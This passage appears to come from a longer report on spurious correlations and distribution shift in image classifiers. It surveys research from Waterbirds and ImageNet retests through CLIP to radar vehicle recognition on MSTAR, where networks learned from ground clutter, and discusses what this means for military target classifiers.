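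JTT does need group labels for tuning. Liu and colleagues chose settings such as the length of the first stage by checking worst-group accuracy on a validation set, data held back for this purpose. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The validation set can be small, though: on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was still 86.9% with a tenth of the original validation set (119 images), but it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth.

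Last-layer retraining follows from the grey-background test. An image classifier of this type turns a picture into a list of features, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of them to produce an answer. If the features already describe the bird, only the last layer's weights need to change. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the features of an ERM network, discarded its last layer and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Once the features have been computed, retraining the last layer takes minutes on one graphics processor, even with more than a million images.

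Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes lose important attributes before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all the layers and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA worst group | MultiNLI worst group |
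|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Upweighting | Training and validation | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Subsampling | Training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation, including to train the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

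These results come from several papers with different tuning. Without extra regularisation, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 60.0% to 74.9% across them, so differences of two or three points between methods mean little. The gap between ERM and the best methods is much larger.

### How the methods hold up with scarce data

The Waterbirds validation set is more helpful than the one most developers could expect to have. Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type equally between the backgrounds, and they warn that tuning would be noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set.

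*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested that harder case, with little data, very strong correlations, and the same imbalance in the validation set. This left so few minority examples that choosing settings became unreliable. In these tests, three methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining.

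The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters images just enough to change the model's answer, then adds altered images to the training data to break the spurious correlation. This ranking warrants caution because Bender also led the work that introduced the method, and because the study applied group DRO to a model that was already biased, whereas developers usually apply it from the start.

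Delzer and Bender also tried to replace human group labels with labels from an automated tool, which groups images by the regions that influenced the model. The tool worked poorly when the features were complex or the minority groups were very small, the cases in which a developer would most need it.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied methods for choosing a small subset of the training data to reduce computation. As they trained on smaller and smaller random subsets of Waterbirds, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy dropped substantially. Across ten datasets, choosing difficult examples sometimes gave a subset with a weaker spurious correlation, but this did not reliably produce a more robust model.

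A simpler measure, which requires no group labels, is to train with a larger learning rate, so that each training step changes the network more. Barsbey and colleagues found that this made networks more robust to spurious correlations on a range of datasets, and that it compared well with other settings and forms of regularisation. However, their analysis suggests that it works because the network makes confident mistakes on examples that break the correlation, so the training data must contain some such examples.

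### When every waterbird is on water

Suppose the training set has waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. The label "waterbird" then applies to exactly the same images as the label "water" would. No training procedure can determine from these images and labels alone whether its user wants to classify birds or scenery.

None of the methods above can correct for a training set with no mismatched birds. Group DRO has two empty groups, and both the bird rule and the background rule can reach zero loss on the other two. Upweighting has no mismatched birds to weight, and subsampling has none to keep. The first stage of JTT may misclassify some images, but none will show a mismatched bird. Last-layer retraining has no balanced set to train on. Both rules would also pass a test on randomly held-out data, so it would not show which one the model had learned.

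Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds like this. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on images with grey backgrounds, so it could recognise the birds, probably in part because of its earlier training on ImageNet. But nothing in the new training images gave it a reason to rely on the bird rather than the background. The researchers needed images from outside the training set to discover the problem.

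A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on the background can make the missing examples by pasting objects onto other backgrounds. Waterbirds was made in much the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. This made it significantly more accurate on new images of that kind and on objects placed over paintings. A developer of a target classifier could do the same with images of tanks and fields.

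Group DRO can still help when the developer's guess about the spurious attribute is inexact. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct label and 37.8% for ERM. But lipstick is closely related to gender in these photographs, and the experiment did not test a cue that nobody suspected. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like many others, requires the user to know about the spurious correlations and define groups accordingly, which may be difficult in practice.

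Perfect correlations may be rare outside the laboratory, and a large, varied dataset will usually contain some exceptions, which is a good reason to collect varied data. But a handful of exceptions may be too few for tuning, as Delzer and Bender found, and many possible cues, such as the camera or the season, may never vary in the data.

### Models with equal scores that fail differently

D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for cases in which two rules fit the data equally well. They distinguish these from cases in which the shortcut scores higher on the training distribution, where two networks trained the same way should show the same defect.

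In one experiment, researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. On the ordinary test, the networks were almost equally accurate, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The researchers then tested them on altered copies of the same images. On heavily pixelated copies, mean accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary test also poorly predicted which networks would do better on the altered images, so a developer could not have found the most robust network by picking the one with the highest ordinary score.

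Two networks also typically disagreed on about 25% of ordinary images from 113 classes. They disagreed on about 51% of images from ObjectNet, which shows objects from the same classes in more varied positions and settings.

The same thing can happen with a new sensor. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values. The training photographs came from four types of camera. On a fifth type, the AUC varied more between the models than it did on the standard test set. Two of the models also had nearly identical calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

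D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers should test explicitly for any behaviour that the ordinary held-out test does not guarantee. The results apply only to the network tested. If a developer retrains a target classifier, even on the same data with the same settings, the new version may fail in conditions that the old one handled well, so the tests would have to be repeated.

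## ImageNet retests and whether more data solves the problem

Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, and each of the pneumonia networks learned from one or two hospitals. An optimist could argue that brittleness comes from small, narrow datasets and will fade as they grow. Hundreds of millions of web images include some cows on beaches and some tanks on grass, so a model that relies on the background makes mistakes that training can correct. A large enough collection also leaves few conditions out. If this is right, nobody needs to identify each shortcut in advance, and armed forces can expect the problem to shrink with every generation of models.

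Much of the evidence on both sides comes from ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Researchers have retested hundreds of ImageNet classifiers on new pictures of the same kinds of object, and the results can show whether better models are also less brittle.

### Two new tests for existing models

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They used photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals and from the same source, Flickr. Like ImageNet's creators, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures for a class and selected those that belonged to it. The researchers then chose ten pictures per class, matching how often workers had selected pictures from the original test set. The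 resulting 10,000 pictures are known as ImageNetV2.

Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is about one point. Nearly ten years of tuning models to the particular pictures in the old test does not seem to explain them either. If it did, the newest models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one, but they gained slightly more. Recht and colleagues concluded that the two sets of pictures probably differed in some way. To see how much a small difference could matter, they built two more test sets from the same pool, using pictures that a larger share of workers had selected.

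| New test set | Average share of workers who selected a picture | Change in average accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet average accuracy varies by about 14 points between them. That is roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and comparable networks. The selection rate does not fully explain the original drop, since workers selected pictures from the old test set about as often (71%) as the matched ones. The researchers also retested models for CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, and found that the new pictures that were hardest for those models were not significantly harder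 for people.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately changed the conditions in *ObjectNet*. They paid 5,982 people to photograph household objects in their own homes. An app randomly chose which of four rooms each person should use, which of three angles to photograph from and which of 50 ways to turn the object. A chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. The researchers kept 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

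On those 113 classes, six ImageNet models published between 2012 and 2018 showed a 40–45% drop in performance. For one of them, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for backgrounds, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. When Barbu and colleagues counted only the favourable conditions, most of the loss disappeared. Objects in unfamiliar positions therefore mattered at least as much as background shortcuts.

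A few examples of the new conditions did not fix this. Retraining the last layer of the same network on eight ObjectNet pictures per class raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it only to 50%. In a preliminary test, seven people scored around 95%.

In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) objected that many of the pictures show several objects, so a classifier may name the wrong one. When he ran the models on the isolated object, they recovered around 10–15% of the performance loss, but he agreed that they still did drastically worse on ObjectNet.

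### Accuracy on the line

A model's score on the original ImageNet test is a very good guide to its score on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues fitted this line:

accuracy on ImageNetV2 ≈ 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2 points

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for similar lines elsewhere. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to recent neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on an ordinary held-out test. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line.

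R² measures how closely the points fit the line, and it is 1 when every point is on the line. It was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for a satellite task from the WILDS benchmark. The satellite task's training images dated from 2002 to 2013, and its test used the worst-performing region in images from 2016 to 2018. On a WILDS task with new wildlife cameras, R² was 0.881 for networks that had already trained on ImageNet but only 0.536 for networks trained from scratch.

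Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such lines could arise. Give every picture a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill s, and suppose that the classifier gets the picture right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

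Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides gives a quantity that rises in a straight line with skill. This holds for both test sets, so on that stretched scale the new accuracy is a linear function of the old one:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

Suppose the new pictures are just as varied as the old ones (u = 1) but harder on average (v = −0.35). A classifier that scored 80% on the old test scores 69% on the new one, and one that scored 95% scores 90%. The drop shrinks from 11 points to 5 only because the second classifier is more skilled.

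Where these lines hold, there is a good argument for optimism, because anything that raises ordinary accuracy also raises accuracy under shift, even if nobody knows how the data has changed. But when Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the training set, all of them stayed on the same line. More data from the same source therefore helped only by raising ordinary accuracy, and did not reduce the loss that a shift causes at a given level of ordinary accuracy.

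The line also doesn't help much in choosing between models with nearly equal scores, such as the ImageNet networks that differed only in their random seed.

### Effective robustness

Since more accurate models usually do better under shift anyway, a higher score on shifted pictures does not prove that a training method has made a model less brittle. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness, ρ, as accuracy under shift minus what the line predicts:

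ρ(f) = accuracy of f under shift − β(ordinary accuracy of f)

Here β is the line fitted to standard models. Suppose model A scores 85% on ImageNet and 74% on ImageNetV2, while model B scores 75% and 69%. The line above predicts 1.11 × 85 − 20.2 ≈ 74% for A and 1.11 × 75 − 20.2 ≈ 63% for B. A's effective robustness is about zero and B's is about 6 points. (Taori and colleagues fit the line on a stretched scale, which would change these figures slightly.)

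A buyer who expects only pictures like those in ImageNetV2 should still choose A, because it gets more of them right. Effective robustness is more useful for identifying which training methods reduce brittleness, and even then a high value can mislead. Models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to their inputs averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of neighbouring video frames. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without that training.

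Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a method intended to make them more robust. Methods that helped with artificial noise or blur often did little for natural shifts, so passing a test with simulated fog may be a poor predictor of performance in real fog. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts.

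Even those gains were small, and more training pictures did not always bring larger ones. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, while one trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Of two networks trained on the same collection of 300 million pictures, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.23.

### CLIP and the variety of its training data

Much larger gains came in 2021 with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for a picture and its own text more alike, and the lists for mismatched pairs less alike. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a payphone" and picks the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because the model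 needs no labelled training examples for the task.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested zero-shot CLIP on seven datasets with natural shifts from ImageNet, including ObjectNet. CLIP reduced the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, its accuracy fell by about 6 points, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models.

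CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which of them explained its robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one model on the pictures and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. The two models followed roughly the same line and neither came close to CLIP's robustness, so learning from captions made no clear difference when the pictures were the same.

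They next removed most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP's method does produce robust models, a collection of nearly 15 million Flickr pictures called YFCC-15M. A network first learned from the pictures alone. The researchers then trained it to classify using only the 11% of pictures whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name. The result was close to that of a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions:

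| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures first, then simple labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Neither changes to the wording of the phrases nor CLIP's general method of training by comparing pairs explained its robustness. Fang and colleagues ruled out dataset size alone because earlier work had found that random subsets of a dataset produce the same effective robustness as the whole. They concluded that the more varied mix of training pictures was the main cause. Captions helped indirectly by making it possible to use varied web pictures without paying anyone to label them.

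The models in these experiments were far less accurate than the full CLIP, so the conclusion depends on the lines continuing to hold at higher accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports the conclusion, since it classes CLIP-style models trained on the captioned ImageNet pictures as non-robust. This is mostly good news for the optimist, because developers can collect varied data. But another million pictures from the same few cameras would probably not have the same effect.

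### What CLIP had already seen

It is less clear whether CLIP copes better with unfamiliar conditions or was simply trained on a wider range of conditions. Copies of test pictures in the training data do not seem to explain its scores. Radford and colleagues checked 35 datasets for such copies and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. But sketches are not an unfamiliar condition for a model trained on thousands of them, even if none of those sketches is in the test.

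One of CLIP's failures suggests that its accuracy depends heavily on having trained on similar images. It scored only 88% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which was worse than a very simple classifier using the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched the training data and found almost no pictures resembling these digits. They concluded that CLIP does little about the underlying problem of brittle generalisation, and that its training relies instead on the naive assumption that "all data will be effectively in-distribution".

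For an engineer, it may make little practical difference whether a model generalises or has seen something similar, as long as it works on every kind of picture it will encounter. A developer can add handwritten digits to the next training set, and Fang and colleagues mention a later model that used 4 billion captioned images. The score of 88% is therefore weak evidence about today's models. However, adding data reduces brittleness only if the developer has pictures that resemble those the system will encounter.

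*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirms CLIP's advantage on natural shifts but reports that CLIP generally did no better than standard models on the other kinds of shift in the benchmark.

Adapting CLIP to a particular task can also reduce its robustness. Radford and colleagues fitted a new classifier to CLIP's features using the ImageNet training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. Accuracy dropped by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and 4.7 on a set of paintings and other renditions. *Interpreting CLIP* reports somewhat more encouraging results. Its fine-tuned models lost some robustness but kept a significant part of it.

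*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) describes another group's partial remedy, which averages the internal numbers of the original and fine-tuned models. This greatly improved accuracy under shift while keeping accuracy high on the target task. The method could matter in practice because a defence contractor would probably want to fine-tune a general model on military pictures. The contractor would have to test the adapted model, since the original's results under shift may no longer apply.

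### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no reliable linear relationship between accuracy on the ordinary test and accuracy on the shifted one. In one WILDS task, models were trained to detect tumours in microscope images of tissue, and the shifted test used images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that scored 95% on the ordinary test scored anywhere from 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on the new hospital's images. Neither averaging each model's results over ten training runs nor prior training on ImageNet removed this spread. Strong data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced but did not eliminate it.

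Some artificial shifts broke the pattern too. R² was only 0.44 when the researchers added simple random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures. The kind of change therefore matters as well as its size.

They suggest a geometric reason why lines appear in some cases and not others. Imagine two classes as round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, and several classifiers that each separate them with a flat boundary. Each classifier depends only on the direction at right angles to its boundary. If d is large and a shift moves the clouds in a random direction, the movement is almost certainly nearly at right angles to the direction each classifier depends on, so it has little effect on any of them. Other changes, such as wider clouds, affect all the classifiers in the same way, which keeps their accuracies on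 a line. Departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

This argument requires the shift to be independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. An enemy would be doing this if it learned that a classifier relies on sand and parked its vehicles on grass. Good results on several natural shifts would not show how the classifier will perform against such an enemy.

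The relationship can even reverse, as it did for the ground rule in the tank example and for the pneumonia network whose positive images came almost entirely from Mount Sinai. In such cases, the model with the better ordinary score performs worse elsewhere. More data would help only if it weakened the misleading link.

### Images the web does not supply

The argument that more data solves the problem is weakest for kinds of image that are rare on the web. Miller and colleagues compared networks trained from scratch with networks first trained on ImageNet. On the wildlife-camera task, the two groups followed different lines relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift. On the satellite task, prior training raised both kinds of accuracy, but the networks stayed on the same line, so they gained no effective robustness. The researchers guess, but did not test, that ImageNet teaches networks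 to recognise animals from many viewpoints, which helps with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

CLIP also did poorly at fine distinctions, such as those between aircraft variants or car models. Corso and colleagues cite a study in which prior training on ImageNet helped less with such distinctions. A target classifier often has to tell similar vehicles apart from above, sometimes using radar or infrared images, and public images of this kind are scarce.

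If the web cannot supply the images, a developer may have only a few examples to work with. Radford and colleagues asked five people to name 37 breeds of cat and dog in photographs. The people averaged 54% with no examples and 76% after seeing one picture of each breed. CLIP scored 93.5% with no examples. But on ImageNet, a classifier fitted to CLIP's features needed 16 labelled pictures per class to match the accuracy CLIP achieved with none. People seemed much better than CLIP at learning something new from one picture, although CLIP had a great advantage on subjects it already knew from the web. Newer models may have narrowed this gap in learning.

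A weapon's developer also needs more than accuracy. Corso and colleagues compared over 500 models on three real-world tasks and scored them on five properties: ordinary accuracy, accuracy under shift, resistance to malicious inputs, calibration and out-of-distribution detection. Extra training data and fine-tuning from large pre-trained models both improved the overall score. But the five properties were largely independent, so a model that has become more accurate may still be confident when it is wrong.

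The case for more training data is therefore strong where many people have already photographed the conditions in which a system will work. For some military tasks, an army can get the same benefit by collecting its own images across seasons, sensors and terrain, but it cannot collect images of a vehicle or a form of camouflage that the enemy has not yet shown.

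## Radar target recognition that relied on the background

In a well-known story, an army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classified every held-out photograph correctly, but did no better than guessing on a new batch. It had learned to recognise the weather, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without were taken on sunny days.

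The neural net tank story is probably untrue. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions of it from the early 1990s onwards and could not find a primary source for any. The versions disagree about whether the tanks were American or Soviet, whether the pictures were taken from the ground or by satellite, and whether the tanks were photographed in sunshine or under clouds. In one version, the network told the pictures apart by how a laboratory had developed the film.

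Branwen traces the story to a question from an audience. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk, about fifty years earlier, on a network that detected tanks, where he had suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks the speakers were probably Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs for the US Army. An early report from their project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, which would have ruled out this shortcut. But the Army classified the final reports, so Kanal and Randall could not publish results that might have answered the rumour.

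Branwen concludes that the problem is real but the story exaggerates it. Image networks now usually start with training on large, varied collections such as ImageNet, and developers vary the brightness and position of the training pictures. Routine checks would also probably expose such a crude shortcut before anyone fielded the system. Research on radar images provides a documented case for checking some of these arguments.

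### MSTAR and its patches of ground

A synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) travels on an aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes it receives along the way into a picture as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. It works at night and through cloud, but the pictures are hard to read. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) note that an untrained person cannot tell targets apart in them, so a casual look at the data is unlikely to reveal a shortcut.

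The standard public collection of radar images for target recognition is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory developed in the 1990s. An airborne radar imaged parked vehicles from almost every compass direction. The usual task is to tell apart ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured troop carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Networks train on images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17° and are tested on images taken at 15°. Recent networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

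The weakness is in the clutter, the radar echoes from the ground around the vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, credits Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) with showing that the training and test images contain identical clutter, and that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting it. In effect, each type of vehicle appeared with its own ground in both sets of images. Schumacher and colleagues warned against expecting similar scores in real conditions.

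The terrain was all flat grassland. But Li, Yang and colleagues point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) that the height, density and water content of the vegetation all affect the echo. It is not clear exactly why these differences correlate with vehicle types, because, as Shaya notes, the collection details that might explain it are not public. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on a similar accident. Dietterich's students photographed insects in alcohol one species at a time, and his classifier learned the pattern of bubbles, which differed from day to day.

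### Classifying vehicles with the vehicle removed

The simplest test for this shortcut is to train a network on the ground alone. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2018, and their network classified over 40% of MSTAR images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Shaya repeated the test with a modern network already trained on ImageNet, blacking out a square in the middle of every training and test image. The network scored 74.9% with a square 64 pixels wide and 73.3% with a square 96 pixels wide, which left only a 16-pixel frame of ground.

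The small difference between the two figures suggests that the accuracy did not come mainly from radar reflections just outside the vehicle's outline. Some pulses bounce between a vehicle and the ground beside it, so this area can contain real information about the vehicle's shape. If those reflections were the main source, accuracy should have fallen sharply as the square grew.

These results also bear on Branwen's argument. Shaya used a network trained on ImageNet, evened out the contrast of each image, and randomly flipped and shifted the training images. These steps may well stop a network from using overall brightness, but they did not remove the information in the ground. On the other hand, researchers caught the problem on a public benchmark more than twenty years ago, roughly as Branwen would expect.

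As with the chest X-rays, the 73.3% shows only that a shortcut was available. The vehicle was an even better cue, since the network scored 98.5% when Shaya showed it only the 64-pixel square around the vehicle. To find out which cue a network relies on, researchers have to train it on whole images and then test it on altered ones.

Belloni and colleagues did this with a network that scored 98% on MSTAR. They blacked out the vehicle, its radar shadow or the clutter in the test images only. The results varied greatly between vehicles:

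| Vehicle | Whole image | Vehicle hidden | Clutter hidden | Only clutter visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten types | 98% | 27% | 33% | 23% |
| BTR-70 troop carrier | 100% | 29% | 5% | 70% |
| T-72 tank | 97% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun | 99% | 4% | 99% | 4% |

The network recognised the anti-aircraft gun from the gun itself, but relied largely on the surrounding grass to recognise the troop carrier. The figures for images with the clutter blacked out probably overstate this reliance, since the network had not been trained on images with black areas and may have failed partly for that reason.

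Swapping in other real ground is a fairer test. Shaya reports that Geng and colleagues found accuracy fell to 50–60% when they replaced the clutter in the test images. In *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* (2023), Geng, Xu and colleagues also used swaps to vary the ground in the training images, so that the network would cope better when the ground changed.

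### Dividing the credit between vehicle and ground

Li and colleagues used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, to express how much a network relies on the clutter as a single number. Hiding one region at a time would not give such a number, because the effect depends on what else is visible.

Here the members are the clutter (c), the target (t) and its shadow (s). Let v be the network's score for the correct vehicle type when only the listed regions are visible and faint random noise fills the rest. The credit due to the clutter is a weighted average of what it adds to each possible combination:

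φ(c) = ⅓[v(c) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(c,t) − v(t)] + ⅙[v(c,s) − v(s)] + ⅓[v(c,t,s) − v(t,s)]

Suppose the network's score is 0 with nothing visible, 3 with only the clutter, 6 with only the target, 1 with only the shadow, 11 with clutter and target, 4 with clutter and shadow, 7 with target and shadow, and 12 with the whole image. The clutter's contribution is then φ(c) = 1 + 5/6 + 1/2 + 5/3 = 4. The same formula gives 7 for the target and 1 for the shadow, so the three contributions add up to 12 and the clutter accounts for a third of the total score.

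Li and colleagues measured these shares in eight networks with test accuracies between 93% and 98%. The clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four networks it was larger than the target's. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also had the highest clutter share, so a buyer who chose by test accuracy would have picked the network that relied most on clutter.

They then looked for the cue itself. One candidate was the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the target with that of the ground:

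SCR = 20 log₁₀(mean target brightness / mean clutter brightness)

The signal-to-clutter ratio differed between vehicle types but followed nearly the same pattern in the training and test sets. Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter in each image to set the ratio at random between 11 and 14 decibels, regardless of vehicle type. The clutter then contributed less to the networks' decisions, which confirms that they had used the ratio to help tell vehicles apart. Networks with many parameters still relied on the ground, apparently because rescaling changes its brightness but not its texture.

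### A newer dataset with several scenes

ATRNet-STAR is a newer and larger collection than MSTAR, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, from bare soil to city streets. Shaya found that a network could still name the vehicle type in 63.3% of its test images with the vehicle blacked out, against 2.5% for guessing. The official split for this test divides the images between training and testing at random, so some of that score may come from near-duplicate views of the same spot.

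A second official split trains on two simple scenes and tests on three cluttered ones. Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on an 80-pixel square around the vehicle, and on the ground outside it:

| Visible to the network | Held-out images from training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Ground outside the square | 75.6% | 6.9% |

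Cutting away the ground made the network slightly worse in the familiar scenes and 8 points better in the new ones, which is good evidence that the ground had been causing some of its errors. But most of the loss remained. Part of the reason may be that the square still contained a lot of ground, since the typical vehicle fills a box about 45 by 45 pixels, less than a third of the square's area. Cluttered surroundings may also change how the vehicles themselves appear on radar. Shaya's 30.8% is close to 33.6%, the best published result he cites for networks using the same kind of image.

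He also tested SARATR-X, a general-purpose radar model trained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle hidden, it was 4 to 6 points more accurate on both datasets than the other network, which was first trained on photographs, so it had learned more about the ground. In the new scenes, it scored only 16.8% on whole images. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that SARATR-X learned to model terrain well because it was originally trained to fill in hidden parts of radar images. This is a single-author study of one such model, and other ways of adapting the model might do better.

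### Why military collections stay incomplete

An army could in principle remove the correlation between vehicle and ground from its training data by imaging every vehicle in every kind of place, but the number of images rises quickly. Imaging one type of vehicle at every degree of the compass and four depression angles takes 1,440 images. With five turret positions and four kinds of ground, the total is 28,800. The turret positions matter because, as *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains, a vehicle's echo depends on its moving parts, configuration, material and camouflage, and even small changes of angle can alter which parts reflect most strongly.

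An army can collect radar images of its own tanks by driving them around a test range, but it has to capture or buy an opponent's tanks and may get only one, in one configuration. Images from real operations show a vehicle only from the angles the aircraft happened to fly, and often nobody can confirm what the vehicle was. Secrecy also keeps governments, and sometimes agencies within one government, from pooling their images.

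Shaya measured how much missing training angles lowered scores on ATRNet-STAR, keeping the number of training images constant. Networks averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Those trained at a single angle scored 83–89% on held-out images from that angle. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, though it might with a larger total.

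Adding training images at the test angle for only some vehicles can lower accuracy on the rest. Shaya trained networks on images taken at 15° and tested them at 60°. When no vehicle type had training images at 60°, accuracy was 22.4%. When 30 of the 40 types had them, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%, and the network labeled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30. It seems to have learned that any image taken at 60° must show one of those 30 types.

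A target classifier trained mostly on military vehicles could make the same mistake with a civilian truck. Shaya proposes comparing the radar's angle with the nearest angle on file for each candidate vehicle, and passing the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This check is easy because the radar's angle is always known. An autonomous weapon has no analyst to consult, so the equivalent rule would be to hold fire.

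### Training on simulated images

Simulation could fill some of the gaps. An engineer can build a three-dimensional model of a vehicle and compute the radar echo the vehicle would return from any angle. To study how well this works, the Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE in 2019, a set of 1,345 image pairs, each matching a measured image from MSTAR with a simulated image of the same vehicle type from the same angles.

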